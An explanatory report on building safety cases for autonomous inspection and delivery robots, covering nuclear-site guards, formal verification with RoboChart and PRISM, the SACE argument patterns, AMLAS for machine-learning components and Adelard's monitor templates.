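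The case's top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. The claims under it cover the choice of design, the hazards, the safety requirements, the design's compliance with those requirements, the site's safety management, and compliance with standards. Anderson and Dennis mention several hazards, including a hydrogen explosion at the surface and a dead robot that nobody can retrieve, but they work through only one, a collision with the pond or its contents. They offer two alternative arguments that this hazard is controlled. Method 1 relies on a guard, a protective function separate from the robot's main controller. Method 2 bases the safety claim on part of the robot's own decision-making.

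### Tolerable risk, and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A British nuclear safety case must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk is intolerable if it is so high that only exceptional circumstances could justify it. It is ALARP if the operator has taken every reasonable measure to reduce it. The ALARP requirement applies to all activities under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

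An operator can therefore pass the first test and still fail the second. Suppose the risk of a collision is already tolerable, but a cheap bumper would halve it. The operator has to fit the bumper or explain why that would be unreasonable. In the hospital example, the robot only had to meet a fixed limit on strikes. Under ALARP, meeting a fixed limit is not enough, so the operator has to compare the chosen design with the alternatives in the safety case.

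Operators usually satisfy ALARP by following established good practice, and use cost-benefit analysis only where no suitable practice exists. This is awkward for autonomous robots, which have little established practice to follow. Anderson and Dennis also say that the simplest effective protection is always preferable. They assume that an earlier study found an autonomous robot necessary, so their case doesn't explain why a remote-controlled boat wouldn't be enough. A real case would have to explain this. Anderson and Dennis do allow an operator to argue that the long-term benefits of trying a prototype outweigh its immediate disadvantages.

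They estimate that a collision in their pond would cause a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts. They write that the same approach would work for doses of 2 to 20 millisieverts, which is still below the basic safety level for workers on the site. These modest doses matter to the argument because regulators expect more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

### Method 1: a guard that cuts the power

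The guard in Method 1 is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The guard works without the image classifier or the navigation software. An engineer can test the switches and relays, look up how often such components fail, and calculate how reliable the guard is.

It would be slightly too strong to say that Method 1 needs no claim at all about the autonomy. Anderson and Dennis require a minimal one: that the robot does not call on the guard too often. Frequent stops would wear out the components and tempt operators to switch the guard off. There is an arithmetical reason as well. If the robot calls on the guard D times a year, and the guard fails with probability p each time, the expected number of unprotected contacts is

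D × p per year.

If p, the guard's probability of failing on a demand, is 1 in 1,000, then a guard that faces ten demands a year fails on average once a century. With 10,000 demands a year, the same guard fails ten times a year. Somebody therefore has to measure how often the autonomous controller needs the guard to step in, but they don't need to understand why.

The method is also crude. A person steering the boat would back away from an obstacle, but the whiskers only cut the power. The robot then floats until somebody intervenes, and if nobody can retrieve it, it becomes another hazard. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use Method 1 now, though they would lose some of the benefits of autonomy.

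### Method 2: a controller that carries part of the claim

Under Method 2 the robot steers around the obstacle, so the decision to steer becomes part of the safety argument. Anderson and Dennis think it is currently infeasible to place a safety claim on the image classifier. They therefore add a second sensor, such as an ultrasonic or laser device, with conventional software that engineers can develop to an established safety standard. If either the classifier or the second sensor detects an obstacle, a separate rule-based controller takes evasive action.

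Suppose the classifier misses one obstacle in 10 and the second sensor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 1,000. But nobody can support the classifier's figure, so the safety case can count only the second sensor's one in 100. The classifier may make the robot safer in practice without making the safety case stronger. A drawback of using both is that a false alarm from either makes the robot swerve.

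The controller repeatedly reads the sensors, applies whichever rule fits and acts. Because its rules are explicit, a program model checker can search every behaviour of the code itself, rather than of a separate model, for one that breaks a requirement. Anderson and Dennis propose MCAPL, a set of academic tools for writing and checking such controllers.

Regulators expect two further kinds of support for safety software. The first, "production excellence", is evidence of good control over how the developers built and checked it. The second is independent checking of the finished software on its final hardware, which can include statistical testing. MCAPL is written in Java, but Anderson and Dennis would prefer a safety-critical language and operating system. They also knew of no program model checker that could express time limits, so model checking could not show that the robot would steer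 away in time to avoid a wall. They suggest adding a timer that triggers a default, such as Method 1's complete stop, if the evasive action is late. Method 2, as they describe it, may therefore still need something like Method 1 as a backup.

They blamed the gap mainly on a lack of languages and tools rather than methods, and expected Method 2 to become feasible in the medium term. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop, still lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

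### A prototype of the verified guard

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a partial version of Method 2 on a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot. Its ordinary navigation software comes from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software that nobody has fully verified. A small separate program monitors the laser scanner. Its only rule is to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

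The team checked this program with the model checker in MCAPL. The checker cannot express time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually":

□(too close → ◇ stopped).

A robot that drives into a wall and then stops satisfies this formula. The requirement began as a safety goal, but the formula has the logical form of a progress goal with no deadline. The proof also doesn't show that the wheels have stopped turning, because "stopped" is a fact that the program records in its own memory after it sends the stop command.

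A second piece of software, between the navigation system and the motors, passes on speed commands but replaces them with zero when the safety program requests a stop. Benjumea and colleagues proved this for a version rewritten in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, but the robot runs a Python version. In the Dafny version, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, while the paper describes normal driving resuming once no new stop signals arrive. If the robot does work that way, it would also resume driving if the connection broke, whereas the whisker guard needs no message from another program.

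In the tests, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that the team had to adjust the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times afterwards. Anderson and Dennis had warned about this problem of frequent demands. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time.

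The prototype's safety program and navigation software share a computer and a laser scanner. If the scanner misses an obstacle, both programs miss it, so the prototype lacks the independent check that Method 2 depends on. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two systems in a final version. They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything their safety program does so far. They use software because it might later do more, such as guide the robot back to a door, but that behaviour would be harder to verify than a stop.

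Two of these problems are gaps in the argument that a faster or better-certified model checker would not close. Benjumea and colleagues note that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may stop somewhere dangerous. They have also not shown that the navigation software and the safety program are safe together.

### What regulators asked for in Manchester

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met engineers and researchers at the University of Manchester. The six bodies were ONR, the Health and Safety Executive, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. The regulators spoke about the difficulties of assuring autonomous inspection robots and the evidence they would expect. Mixed groups then discussed how assurance cases for these robots should differ from those for machines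 with human operators. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion without attributing answers to particular bodies.

Much of the difference comes from the missing operator. A person driving a track vehicle can notice a trespasser and stop, and a conventional safety case can rely on that. The group that discussed rail robots noted that human-operated systems often handle trespassers better. Without an operator, the case needs a new goal about detecting people on the track, with evidence to support it. Similarly, the nuclear group wanted the case to specify how the robot deals with failures when no human intervenes.

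That group also said that authors should limit the safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system and use proven technology alongside them. They wanted the case to consider hardware that compensates for software errors, which is close to the reasoning behind Method 1. Like the rover team, they also worried that a robot might not finish its job, because mapping errors could make it miss part of an inspection.

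The expected evidence included simulation and physical tests, explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, coverage of both normal and fallback modes, and proof that a person can intervene when needed. Tests also had to show that the AI and the safety system are independent. The Scout Mini prototype could not yet pass such a test because the two shared a scanner and a computer.

The list gives developers broad guidance. It covers the subjects a case should address but doesn't specify how reliable perception has to be or how many tests are enough. To make the expectations more concrete, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reference assurance cases, which are worked templates that developers and regulators could both use.

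### A robot that patrols four waypoints

Some of the same researchers give a more detailed example in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). A ground robot, such as a Scout Mini, patrols a nuclear store. It visits four waypoints in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must stay out of forbidden zones and end the mission early if its battery runs low. The example is illustrative, and the evidence comes from models rather than a working robot.

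A component called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the part that drives the wheels. It compares each radiation reading with two thresholds, R₁ and the higher R₂, and sets one of three modes:

- **Patrol:** The robot follows its route at full speed.
- **Caution:** Above R₁, it continues along the route at reduced speed.
- **Emergency Retrieval:** Above R₂, it halts where it is and waits for somebody to recover it.

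In the last two modes, the wrapper ignores commands from the operator and the navigation software. The robot never leaves Emergency Retrieval by itself, so one reading above R₂ before the last waypoint ends the patrol. The robot then meets every safety goal about its own movement but not the goal of visiting all four waypoints.

Halting is less clearly the safe response to radiation. The robot stops where the dose rate exceeds the critical threshold, and its electronics keep absorbing radiation while it waits. If a person has to walk in to fetch it, the halt causes the human exposure that the robot was supposed to prevent. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe this mode as triggering "immediate withdrawal" when they discuss guidance by the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators, but in the scenario and both formal models the robot stays where it is. A full safety case would need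 a goal about where the robot ends up, as well as one about its speed.

A robot that crosses a 10-metre stretch at half speed receives twice the radiation dose, because it spends twice as long there. Abeywickrama and colleagues nevertheless say that Caution mode, which slows the robot, limits exposure. If its sensor samples at a steady rate, the slower robot does get more readings per metre, so it could stop nearer the edge of a hot area. The argument would need a reason why that benefit outweighs the extra time.

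### What the RoboChart checks cover

The team modelled the robot twice. The first model is in RoboChart, a language that describes robot software as state machines, which move between named states when events occur. A model checker called FDR4 then tests assertions about the model. The main ones are:

- **A1–2:** The wrapper is deterministic and never gets stuck with no possible next step.
- **A3:** The robot visits the waypoints in strict order.
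- **A4 and A5:** Each radiation reading leads to the right speed command, and the speed changes immediately when the wrapper detects a hazard.
- **A6:** The wrapper blocks operator and navigation commands in Caution and Emergency Retrieval.
- **A7:** Once in Emergency Retrieval, the system stays there until the mission ends.
- **A8:** The mission aborts as soon as the battery falls below its threshold.

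FDR4 found both parts of A1–2 true. It explored 209 states and 415 transitions, or 624 transitions in the version that includes time. With so few states, the wrapper is much easier to check than a whole robot such as the rover. But A1–2 concerns only whether the software can carry on predictably, so a wrapper that responded to critical radiation by commanding full speed could still pass.

A4 allows the wrapper to command only speed 2 after a green reading, speed 1 after an amber reading and speed 0 after a red reading. FDR4 tests this by checking that the specification allows every sequence of events the wrapper can produce. This test alone would accept a wrapper that reads the sensor and then does nothing, because doing nothing is never a forbidden event. A1–2 rules this out by requiring that the wrapper can always do something next. Since A4 allows only the correct speed command at that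 point, that command must be available. A4 sets no time limit, so a different assertion has to cover the delay.

### What the PRISM model adds

In this study, RoboChart and FDR4 show whether something can happen but not how often, so the team built a second model in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, in which each change of state has a fixed probability. On each move between waypoints, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. Otherwise, it takes a radiation reading at the new waypoint. The reading has an 8% chance of being at warning level and a 2% chance of being critical. Abeywickrama and colleagues chose these numbers for an illustrative model and did not measure them at a real site.

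PRISM answers two kinds of question. "P = ?" asks for a probability, and "P ≥ 1" asks whether something is certain. F means "eventually" and G means "always", like ◇ and □. Five of the properties are:

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability that the mission succeeds | P = ? [F loc = 4] |
| Probability that the robot never enters a forbidden zone | P = ? [G loc ≠ 5] |
| Probability of success within five steps | P = ? [F≤5 loc = 4] |
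| Caution mode always means reduced speed | P ≥ 1 [G (sw = 1 → vel = 1)] |
| Emergency Retrieval always means a complete stop | P ≥ 1 [G (sw = 2 → vel = 0)] |

Here loc is the robot's location (4 stands for success and 5 for a forbidden zone), sw is the wrapper's mode and vel is the speed.

The model is simple enough to work out the price of the emergency stop by hand. Completing the patrol takes four moves. With no emergency stop, the robot succeeds if it avoids the forbidden zones on all four, which has probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1%. With the stop, it must also avoid a critical reading after each of the first three moves. If the wrapper always reacts before the next move, the probability of success is

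0.99⁴ × 0.98³ ≈ 90.4%.

In the model printed in the paper's appendix, however, nothing makes the wrapper react first. After a critical reading, the next move and the switch to Emergency Retrieval are both available, and in this type of model PRISM chooses between available steps with equal probability. The operator's commands are sometimes available too, but they change neither the location nor the mode. So half the time the robot drives on, and a new reading replaces the critical one. The hand calculation gives these outcomes:

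| Outcome | No emergency stop | Wrapper always reacts first | Model as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the patrol | 96.1% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Enters a forbidden zone | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Halts and awaits retrieval | 0% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

If the wrapper works as described, the emergency stop prevents nearly six patrols in every hundred from succeeding. The printed model misses about half of the emergency stops, which makes the robot look more successful. A reader who saw only the 93.2% figure could not tell that some of those successes came from ignoring critical radiation.

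The property meant to catch this would not do so reliably. According to its description, it guarantees that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval, but the printed formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 ∧ sw = 2)],

where rad = 2 is a critical reading. It requires every mission to include, at some point, a critical reading with the robot in Emergency Retrieval. A perfectly safe mission on which every reading is normal violates it. The intended claim needs "whenever", as in

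P ≥ 1 [G (rad = 2 → F sw = 2)].

This is the same kind of slip as the missing "always" in the rover's requirements, and again the English description looks right.

The battery threshold is also flawed, because in this model the abort rule can never apply before the patrol is complete. The mission should abort when the charge falls below 30%, but every mission starts at 100% and each move uses at most 20 points (20 in Patrol mode, 10 in Caution mode). After three moves in Patrol mode the robot still has 40%, so it makes the last move and finishes with 20%. A successful patrol at full speed therefore always ends below the safe minimum, and the model doesn't include a journey home.

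The two models also appear to differ on what happens after a warning. Under A4, a green reading leads to full speed. In the PRISM model, no step leads from Caution back to Patrol, so a robot that slows down stays slow for the rest of the mission. Either design could be reasonable, but evidence from the two models supports a single argument only if they describe the same wrapper. The rover team wrote a separate goal, G5-A1, for that kind of consistency.

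### From a result to a goal

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a program called PRISM2GSN that turns PRISM's results into an argument. When an engineer saves the file of properties, it runs PRISM, reads the results and writes a goal structure that AdvoCATE, the NASA tool used for the rover, can display. For the complete-stop property, with the wording shortened, the structure looks like this:

- Goal: The safety wrapper satisfies its verified properties.
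  - Strategy: Argue over each property.
    - Goal: Emergency Retrieval mode always enforces a complete stop.
      - Context: P ≥ 1 [G (sw = 2 → vel = 0)].
      - Solution: PRISM's result for this property (true).

The property holds in the printed model because the step that changes the mode to 2 also sets the speed to 0, and no later step changes either.

Automatic generation prevents copying errors and keeps each result next to its formula. It cannot check whether the formula matches the meaning of the goal. The faulty property about critical radiation would produce a goal of the same form as a correct one, with "critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval" in one box and a formula about something else in the next. The rover team accompanied its battery proof with goals about the translation, the tools and the consistency of the models. PRISM2GSN generates none of these, so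 an author has to add them. Engineers also have to link results from RoboChart by hand.

### Reopening a goal while the robot is at work

A proof made before deployment depends on assumptions that may later turn out to be false. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose labels that attach those assumptions to the goals that need them. Someone writing an assurance case could label a goal with the condition that a runtime monitor should check, an identifier for the monitor, and an estimate of the effort needed to produce the evidence again.

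As an invented example, suppose the complete argument assumes that the radiation sensor delivers a reading every second. If the sensor goes silent for five seconds, the monitor reports a violation. The goal about responding to high radiation is then labelled "Reopened", with the monitor's log attached. The proof about the wrapper is still correct, because the wrapper would respond properly to any reading it received. But the proof no longer supports a claim about the robot in the store, and the people responsible can see which claim is affected.

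A second kind of monitor would keep a numerical confidence score for each goal and reopen the goal if the score fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. Several methods could combine the evidence into a score, but the team leaves the choice to future work, so 0.95 has no definite meaning yet.

Afterwards, engineers would sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would then decide which evidence to replace first, based on cost and importance for safety. Rerunning PRISM costs less than a new analysis by specialists. When new evidence arrives, the goal gets the label "EvidenceProvided" and a new version number.

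Only the design-time part of this exists. The team built the two models, checked them, wrote PRISM2GSN and typed some of the labels into the generated argument by hand. The runtime monitors, confidence scores, automatic reopening and analysis of changes are proposals.

Reopening a goal in the diagram also doesn't stop the robot. In the example with the silent sensor, the wrapper receives no high reading, so it stays in Patrol mode. The proposed identifiers would link each monitor to a protective action as well as to a goal, and the action matters more in the first few seconds. A guard that halts the robot when readings stop would protect the site. Engineers would then see from the reopened goal that they shouldn't send the robot out again until they have replaced the sensor or changed the argument.

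A monitor can be wrong, for example if its sensor is stuck at a normal reading. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes two relevant earlier ideas. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy search a safety case for possible challenges to its claims and, for each one, identify counter-evidence that a monitor could detect during operation. Another group adds monitors that check the first monitors, and includes them in the argument as defeaters. On the patrol robot, such a monitor could compare the radiation sensor's readings with those of a second sensor.

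### Evidence from models of other robots

Yan and colleagues also use RoboChart, but they automate more of the work of getting from a requirement to evidence. Once an engineer has filled in the template for a requirement, software writes the formal assertion, sends it to a suitable tool, such as FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle, and puts the result into the assurance case. If a check fails, the software records the failure in the case, so an old favourable result cannot stay attached to the goal. In four case studies, writing the assertions and inserting the evidence took less than a second in total for each robot, not counting the checks themselves.

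One of the four is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. The top goal is that it delivers the mail, and one requirement beneath it is that the probability of running out of power at any given office is below 0.5. The reported results for the first three offices are all "true", and PRISM examined about 644,000 states in roughly 40 seconds for each. But a robot could meet this limit at every office and still be certain to run out of power somewhere. If it were equally likely to do so at each of the eight offices, the probability for each would be only 0.125. Another requirement is that the robot has at least one possible path on which it doesn't get stuck, which a robot that nearly always gets stuck could satisfy. Automation can keep the evidence for these goals up to date, but a reviewer still has to notice that meeting them doesn't show that the robot will deliver the mail.

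In *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, Rafiq, Bishop and Watson (2026) examine whether the part of a robot that runs the mission and the part that protects the robot behave correctly together, a question the Scout Mini prototype left open. Their robot inspects underground tunnels. They derived requirements from a hazard analysis and verified models covering 29 behaviours, which deal with gas, water coming in, unstable slopes, corrosion and poor visibility. They checked the mission supervisor and the safety supervisor separately, then together. The combined check matters because each supervisor can be correct when checked alone and still issue a command when the other isn't ready for it. This check covers only the supervisors' logic, so an assurance case for the tunnel robot would also need evidence that its sensors detect gas and water in time.

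## SACE: a set of argument patterns for a whole autonomous system

The rover, the patrol robot and the tunnel robot each had strong evidence about part of the machine, usually its control logic, and much less about the rest. Engineers who want to make a safety argument for the whole machine can start from the patterns in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The guidance divides the work into eight stages, each ending with a pattern to fill in. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last stage, which covers verification.

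Hawkins and colleagues assume that a company using SACE already runs an ordinary safety process, and their guidance covers only what autonomy makes harder. It deals with a single machine, and only with the work done before that machine enters service. They leave the choice of acceptance criterion to others. For driverless cars, they note that the Law Commission asked the British public to choose between three standards, none of which won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver.

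### The top-level pattern

Two patterns form the core of the argument, and they are joined here with shorter wording. A tier is a level of detail in the design. The whole robot is tier 0, its subsystems are tier 1, and so on.

- Goal G0: {Robot} is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
  - Context: description of {robot}; {definition of sufficiently safe}.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over operation inside and outside the operating context.
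    - Context C1: The operating context.
    - Goal G1: {Robot} is sufficiently safe inside its operating context.
      - Goal G3: {Robot} sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario.
        - Context C2: The list of hazardous scenarios.
        - Strategy S2: Argue over the safe operating concept.
          - Goal G4: The design and development of {robot} satisfy the safe operating concept.
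            - Context C3: The safe operating concept.
            - Strategy S3: Argue over the safety requirements at {tier n}.
              - Context C4: The safety requirements at {tier n}.
              - Goal G5, repeated for each requirement: The design at {tier n} addresses {requirement}. Support it with G8, G9 or both.
                - Context C5: The design at {tier n}.
                - Goal G8: Evidence at {tier n} shows that {robot} satisfies {requirement}.
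                - Goal G9: The design at {tier n+1} addresses {requirement}. (Repeat from S3.)
              - Goal G6: The team acceptably manages the hazardous failures that the {tier n} design could introduce.
    - Goal G7: {Robot} remains sufficiently safe outside its operating context.

The safe operating concept is the set of requirements and restrictions on the robot's behaviour that should keep the hazardous scenarios under control.

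On the diagram, a small black square beside each of C1 to C5 marks an assurance claim point, where the author must attach a separate argument for trusting that element. Here the hazard list has its own argument and evidence, whereas the hospital example only assumed that its list was complete.

| Stage | What the team produces | Top claim of the pattern it fills | Goal it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
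| 1. Operating context | Operating domain, capabilities, operating scenarios | The context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation | G1, safety inside that context |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analysis of the robot's decisions, validated list of scenarios | The list contains every hazardous scenario | G3, mitigation of each one |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Requirements on the whole robot, restrictions on its use | The concept sufficiently mitigates every scenario | G4, a design that satisfies the concept |
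| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each tier | The requirements keep the intent of those in the tier above | G5, a design that addresses each requirement |
| 5. Design | Design, log of decisions, justification, review | The design makes it possible to meet the requirements | G6, control of the failures it could introduce |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Failure analysis and mitigations | G6 itself | Any new requirements, which return to stage 4 as further G5 goals |
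| 7. Outside the context | Strategy for minimising risk outside the domain | G7 itself | A claim that the robot carries out the strategy, for stage 8 to verify |
| 8. Verification | Strategy, plan, log and results | G8 itself | None; the argument ends in evidence |

Although the table lists the stages in sequence, teams repeat stages 4 to 6 for every tier, and a discovery late in the design can send them back to the list of scenarios.

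### An office delivery robot, stage by stage

One of the guidance's recurring examples is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Hawkins and colleagues use it mostly in the early stages and never carry it through to a test report, so the requirements, numbers and evidence below are invented.

In stage 1, the team writes down what the robot does by itself. This robot drives itself but doesn't load or unload, and a person has to load it safely. The description of the operating domain must give the positions and materials of walls and doors, because some sensors, such as laser scanners, can't detect translucent ones. The team also lists scenarios, such as the robot and a member of staff approaching a right-angled corner from opposite directions, because any scenario it misses won't be mitigated.

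In stage 2, the team breaks each scenario into steps and examines every decision. Suppose the robot reaches a point where an object may be in its path. It can carry on, slow down, steer round or stop. For each option, the team considers whether an object is really there and whether the robot has detected one. If a box is there and the robot carries on at full speed, it hits the box, whether it failed to detect the box or detected it and selected the wrong action. Both cases give the same hazardous scenario, in which the robot is following a planned path with a static object in it and keeps its speed and direction. What the robot detected is a possible cause, which the team analyses later.

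The guidance prints an extract of nine of the 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations for this robot. The extract leaves out the cases where the robot sees an object that isn't there. Hawkins and colleagues show that these cases can matter too, using the example of a car that stops for a non-existent cyclist and gets hit from behind.

In stage 3, the team turns the scenario into a requirement on the whole robot: "While the robot is moving, when a static object is in its path, the robot shall stop or steer round it without contact." The team can also restrict where or how the robot operates after a failure. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors, for example, might continue only at low speed.

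Stage 4 splits this requirement among the subsystems. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 0.5 metres per second every second on a wet floor. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, its stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a = 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 metres.

The team might therefore require the detector to report any visible object within 1.5 metres, and the brakes to achieve that rate on a wet floor. This is enough in a straight corridor, but at the corner from stage 1 the robot may not see a box until it is 0.8 metres away. If there is no room to steer round the box, the robot hits it even though both subsystems meet their requirements. A third requirement, to slow to 0.5 metres per second before corners, cuts the stopping distance to 0.4 metres. Hawkins and colleagues want a written explanation of why the lower requirements preserve the intent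 of the higher one, which is more than the parent and child labels in FRET provide.

Stage 5 covers design decisions, such as backup components and runtime monitors. A second identical sensor is a poor backup because it fails in the same conditions as the first. In Stage 6, the team examines what the chosen design could do wrong even if it meets every requirement. For the office robot, the team finds that the object detector can miss translucent walls and proposes adding a second sensor of a different type. The team then has to repeat the analysis because the new sensor may also fail.

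Stage 7 deals with a robot that has left its operating domain. The team must show that the robot recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and minimises risk on the other side. Robots often have to use a simplified version of the boundary. In one of the guidance's examples, a drone can fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour with gusts up to 20, and it uses a cautious limit of 12 on wind speed. If the drone measures average wind, it would classify a day with an average of 10 and gusts of 25 as safe. The pattern includes the goal that the robot's interpretation of the boundary is appropriate, so the team would need to explain why the simplified boundary leaves out gusts.

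Handing control to a person is one way to reduce risk outside the domain, but it can be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. At 30 metres per second, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

In stage 8, a requirement supported by tests needs four claims: the robot passed, the tests were sufficient, the team ran them in a trustworthy way, and the test robot represents the real one. A requirement supported by formal verification needs similar claims, including that the formula captures the requirement and that the model represents the robot. The rover team wrote goals of this kind by hand, and PRISM2GSN left them out.

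Filled in for the box in the corridor, and without the strategies, one branch looks like this:

- Goal G1: The delivery robot is sufficiently safe in the third-floor office.
  - Context C1: Corridors with glass partitions and sometimes wet floors; the robot drives but does not load.
  - Goal G3: The robot sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario.
    - Context C2: The list, including "a static object is in the path and the robot keeps its speed and direction".
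    - Goal G4: The design and development of the robot satisfy the safe operating concept.
      - Context C3: The concept, including "the robot shall stop or steer round it without contact".
      - Goal G5: The design of the whole robot addresses the no-contact requirement.
        - Goal G9: The design of the subsystems addresses it.
          - Goal: The detector reports any visible object within 1.5 metres. (Undeveloped.)
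          - Goal: The robot slows to 0.5 metres per second before corners. (Undeveloped.)
          - Goal: The brakes achieve the required rate on a wet floor.
            - Goal G8: Tests show that the brakes meet this requirement.
              - Goal: The robot passed the tests. Solution: Braking test results.
              - Goal: The tests cover the loads and floor surfaces in the domain. Solution: Verification plan.
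              - Goal: The team ran the tests in a trustworthy way. Solution: Verification log.
              - Goal: The test robot represents the robot in service. Solution: Verification plan.

### How AMLAS supports a learned component

The goal about the detector is the hardest to support if the detector uses machine learning. Its developers train it on labelled images instead of writing detailed rules, so a reviewer can't check the code against a specification in the usual way. For such components, Hawkins and colleagues refer teams to a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* with the example of a stop-sign detector for a driverless car. They designed it mainly for models trained on labelled data before deployment, rather than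 for large language models.

The AMLAS argument connects to the SACE argument where a safety requirement is allocated to a learned component. Its top goal is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. An assumption attached to this goal is that the system safety process identified those requirements correctly. SACE provides the argument for that assumption, so a team that uses AMLAS alone has to support it in some other way.

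For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements:

- It detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The developers then need a target that they can measure on images. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single kind of sign, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reports that are correct) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds). Suppose a detector makes no false reports and finds 92% of the signs, but never finds the other 8%. Its average precision is 1 × 0.92 = 0.92, so it meets the target but not the 95% requirement. A target of 0.90 is therefore too low to guarantee that requirement.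 The AMLAS pattern covers this step with the goal that the machine-learning requirements are a valid development of the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must justify the target against all three safety requirements.

The claims about data have four parts. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the model to meet its safety requirements:

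- Relevant data resemble what the car's own camera will see. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that Britain doesn't use.
- Complete data cover the expected conditions. The example varies rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign, with three or four levels of each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
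- Accurate data have correct labels. Each box drawn around a stop sign must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it.
- Balanced data contain enough examples of each class, including the rare ones.

For training, the team must show that it chose a suitable type of model, parameters and development process, and that the selected model meets the requirements on internal test data. The team justifies its choices mainly with a log of decisions and the reasons for them, and uses test results to support the claim that the model works. In the example, the developers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, so they have to explain why a truck's view of the road is similar enough.

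Verification requires new data, which people independent of the developers collect and keep hidden from them. These data should be deliberately difficult, such as images of a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Mathematical proof can help a little. The tool DeepCert can prove that, for each image in the verification set, adding fog up to a certain level won't change the classification. The proof doesn't cover streets that nobody photographed, so the team still depends on the claim that its images represent the real roads. In a final stage, the team checks whether the component still meets its requirements once it is installed in the car.

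Even a complete AMLAS argument leaves more doubt than a good argument about conventional software. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine what causes uncertainty in such arguments and which gaps engineers would have to close to match conventional safety-critical systems. They identify extensions to existing methods, but conclude only that combining them "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

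*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists several places where uncertainty can enter a case, including the choice of top claim, the maturity of the theories behind the argument, and the existence and origin of the evidence. For the stop-sign detector, the theory is probably the weakest of these. The team can count correct answers on its images, but has no well-established way to calculate from them how the detector will perform on all the roads where it will be used. The detector's own confidence scores don't solve this. As *GURU* (2026) notes, a model's uncertainty estimates get worse when the inputs differ from its training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

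*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that conventional assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. It therefore proposes minimising the trust that a system places in machine learning.

### Adelard's templates and the safety monitor

A safety monitor is one way to reduce that trust. Adelard, the firm behind Claims-Arguments-Evidence, produced a set of templates in that notation, including one for a monitor, for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British defence ministry. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) had two machines in mind, a surveillance drone and a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. The other templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, and changes to the system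 over time.

SACE divides its argument by whether the robot is inside or outside its domain, while Adelard divides its argument by time. Adelard's top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on three others: the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, the system meets them at deployment, and it will continue to meet them. SACE's top goal also covers the robot's entire operational life, but none of its eight stages takes place after deployment. A robot that gets monthly software updates needs an argument about them, and Adelard has a template for that argument.

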